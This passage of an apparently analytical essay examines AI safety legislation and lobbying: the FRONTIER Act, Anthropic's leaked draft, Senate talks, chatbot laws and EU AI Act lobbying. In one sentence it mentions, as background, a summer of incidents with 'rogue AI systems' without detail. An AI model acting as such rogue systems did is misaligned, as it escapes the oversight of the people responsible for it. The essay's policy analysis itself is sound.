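The biggest difference is who has to go to court. Under FRONTIER, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, while under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could stay in use until a judge ruled. A provisional FRONTIER order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the department needs a new finding to renew it. A developer that ignores an order could pay up to $10 million a day.

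The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives evaluators a reason to be strict. It would revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. But developers would still choose their evaluators, and only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed one. Smaller developers would need a yearly audit by a competent outsider who does not need a licence, so Bullock's warning about cheap audits partly applies to FRONTIER too.

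FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would both override the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws while leaving child-safety laws alone. FRONTIER would replace them with licensed evaluators and a department that could tighten the requirements. If Anthropic's draft became law and proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen it.

### Anthropic's reply

A spokesperson first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After a weekend of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

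Cimino said the company wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a strong national standard, and would rewrite the preemption clause to leave states a larger role. He mentioned standards for evaluators and rules on whether a developer can shut a model down. He also said that some members of Congress will support an AI law only if it limits regulation elsewhere. He added that the damage thresholds came from California's law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

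He was less willing to give up the court petition. Officials could abuse a power as large as halting a model, so he thought a court should apply a real standard, as courts do with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible, and that even workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to halt the model first and argue afterwards.

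An example with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose a court takes ten days to rule and a halt costs the developer and its users $100 million a day, or $1 billion in all. If the model is dangerous, leaving it in use for those ten days causes $20 billion of damage on average. Halting first is worthwhile if the officials have more than a 5% chance of being right. That favours Mowshowitz as long as officials act in good faith. If they used the threat of a halt to punish companies they disliked, most halts would affect safe models and their chance of being right could fall below 5%.

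Anthropic had reason to fear this, since it had already quarrelled with the Trump administration. Hashim thinks the company plainly wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. But FRONTIER deals with the same danger differently, by making orders expire and giving the developer a quick hearing at which the department must justify the order.

The private draft was also weaker than what Anthropic had said in public. In June the company asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a framework that would let governments act on a "significant risk" of catastrophe, a lower bar than an imminent one. Cimino explained that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. But a company that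 opens private talks with a compromise gives up part of its public position before anyone asks it to.

On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft, that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and that the draft's preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said the company's position on regulation hadn't changed.

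If that account is right, the draft shows what a company's specialists wrote without close supervision by its leaders. That fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since people whose job is to worry about risks to their employer will probably write those worries into a bill.

Within four days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, while the text was still easy to change. Most of the critics were specialists who already followed AI policy, and few voters had probably heard of the draft. Transparency seems to have worked here without much public attention. But while Anthropic promised a new preemption clause, it offered only "continuing the dialogue" on the court petition, the part that critics said would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

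### Why FRONTIER complicates the story

FRONTIER, the stronger bill, dates from a quieter time, so the leaked draft alone doesn't show that quiet produces weak AI rules. Hashim says AI safety was much less salient when FRONTIER's sponsors published a first version in June 2026 than it was by October, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems and public warnings from AI companies' employees. Anthropic was still circulating its weaker text in September.

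But June wasn't completely quiet. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the policy debate had already shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities in April. Trump administration officials who had dismissed the risks began to take them seriously. Views changed more among officials and specialists than among voters.

The sponsors worked openly, releasing the first version, the 269-page Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft and setting up a public inbox for comments. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an online post by someone who read every page, called it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far and noted how little discussion it had received. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, said the sponsors had adopted substantive improvements from across the field.

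At least one contested clause changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock thought this override was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. The July version lists the subjects on which states could no longer impose new duties, mainly transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This override is narrower, but it appears to be permanent, because the sponsors' summary of the clause gives no end date.

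FRONTIER's sponsors also avoided a mistake in California's law by requiring developers to report any theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law.

The text still has flaws. The department may raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, officials couldn't extend the law to cover them, and the states would have lost much of their power to do so. The definition of an affiliate mentions only companies linked "through an intermediary". On a plain reading, it leaves out a subsidiary that a developer owns directly, so the subsidiary's spending might not count towards the thresholds. Several cross-references also point to lettered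 subsections that don't exist, because the definitions are numbered. Courts could probably work around the last two problems, but having a public inbox evidently didn't prevent every flaw.

Legislators wrote FRONTIER, while the leaked draft was written by a company it would regulate. That difference, rather than how public each text was, may explain most of the gap between them. FRONTIER is also only a proposal, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed as pending in committee in the autumn. SB 53 lost its audits and larger fines in its last weeks, and nobody yet knows what FRONTIER would lose before a vote.

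OpenAI published its own federal proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal spelled out preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. Publishing a proposal therefore doesn't guarantee that it is balanced.

### Google and the chatbot bills

Laws on chatbots for children get far more public sympathy than laws on frontier models. A September 2026 National Public Radio report on the chatbot laws included a photograph of Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide within a year of starting to use AI chatbots.

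*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google was helping to draft state bills while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. Public concern made a bill more likely but didn't extend to its definitions.

Some exemptions are reasonable. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots leaves out customer-service bots and some voice assistants, and few parents would worry about a bot that tracks a parcel. A general assistant that a lonely teenager uses as a friend is a harder case. The company can truthfully say it didn't design the product for that, and a law that covers products by their intended purpose wouldn't apply to it. Legislators need someone other than the company to tell them how teenagers use the product.

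This case is awkward for people who expect public attention to fix capture. In Gormley's terms, the bill's subject had reached the hearing room, where citizens and politicians are prominent, but its definitions were still in the board room. Reporters also have more reason to investigate lobbying on a bill backed by a grieving parent. Companies may seek similar exemptions in duller bills without anyone investigating.

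### The Senate talks

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, spent the late summer of 2026 negotiating another federal bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

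These terms were closer to FRONTIER than to Anthropic's draft on the power to block, because the company would be the one going to court. But the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

Nobody had published a text of the proposal by mid-September. Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist taking part in them, which means at least one lobbyist knew the terms before the public could read them. Aides and lobbyists often talk to reporters to help or hurt a proposal, so the account may stress what they wanted others to notice.

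Attention did help the bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that a resigning Anthropic researcher jolted some lawmakers by warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold's sources thought the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. This fits Schattschneider's expectation that a bigger public quarrel will push a smaller one aside.

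Congress had passed neither bill by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Amodei has said he will personally lobby on AI laws in Washington and the states in the coming months, according to EconoTimes.

### Lobbying in Brussels

More lobbying records are public in Europe, because people can request documents from EU institutions. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by how people would use them. That suited a tool for screening job applicants but not a general-purpose model, which has many possible uses. In 2022 governments and members of the European Parliament considered putting such models under the strict rules for high-risk systems.

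Billy Perrigo of TIME magazine obtained European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied against classifying general-purpose AI models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The version of the act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate and lighter set of duties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent that spring publicly calling for AI regulation.

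The documents show what OpenAI asked for and what Parliament later did, but they don't prove that one caused the other. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and an official could sincerely agree that risk depends on use. Document requests to the Commission also miss lobbying in national capitals, where the next dispute took place.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. The lobbying succeeded with three large governments even though AI had been heavily covered since ChatGPT made it famous. But Parliament rejected the proposal, and the December compromise put binding duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones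 on the most powerful.

The compromise left most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with nearly a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl investigated the process in 2025 through interviews and documents. They reported that developers had their own workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had much more limited access. Over successive drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks developers must assess to a list of other risks they should consider.

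Both organisations exist to expose lobbying, and disappointed participants have the most reason to talk to them. The final July 2025 code was stricter than their account might suggest. It requires developers of the most powerful models to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. California removed its own audit requirement less than two months later. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that the code did not simply record what developers wanted.

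In July 2025, dozens of chief executives of European companies called for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models mostly unchanged. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of those models up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation. Officials whose work few voters follow will decide whether to use that power.

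### Whether this is capture

In his December reply to Bullock, Amodei argued that people misapply the idea of regulatory capture to AI. Critics had alleged regulatory capture for years, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his June proposals would renew accusations that Anthropic was asking for strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

Amodei has a good case against that version of the charge, as he did over SB 53. The Next Web says Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so it would cover Anthropic and perhaps four rivals. Rules could still hurt smaller companies indirectly, for example if a developer stopped releasing models those companies build on.

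Companies also disagree about how strict the rules should be. When Massachusetts legislators considered language on outside evaluators, Anthropic supported it and OpenAI objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI suggested in its letters that Massachusetts avoid the stricter language by adopting an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, which went further than California's law.

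His argument is much weaker against the worry, raised by Wei and colleagues' experts, that influence will leave the rules too weak. The cuts to SB 53, the exemptions Google sought and Anthropic's draft all fit that worry. A company's sincere belief in AI safety doesn't remove the worry, since the draft came from the developer that had asked most publicly for strict rules.

Most of this evidence shows what companies asked for. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that officials changed a rule because of the industry and that this harmed the public. The evidence on SB 53 comes closest, because the committee analysis attributes several cuts to opponents' concerns, though people who wanted a lighter law would say the public gained. Anthropic's draft hasn't changed any law, but Politico has published it. If Congress passes a federal AI law, anyone can compare the two texts line by line,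 as the New York Times did with Citigroup's recommendations in 2013.
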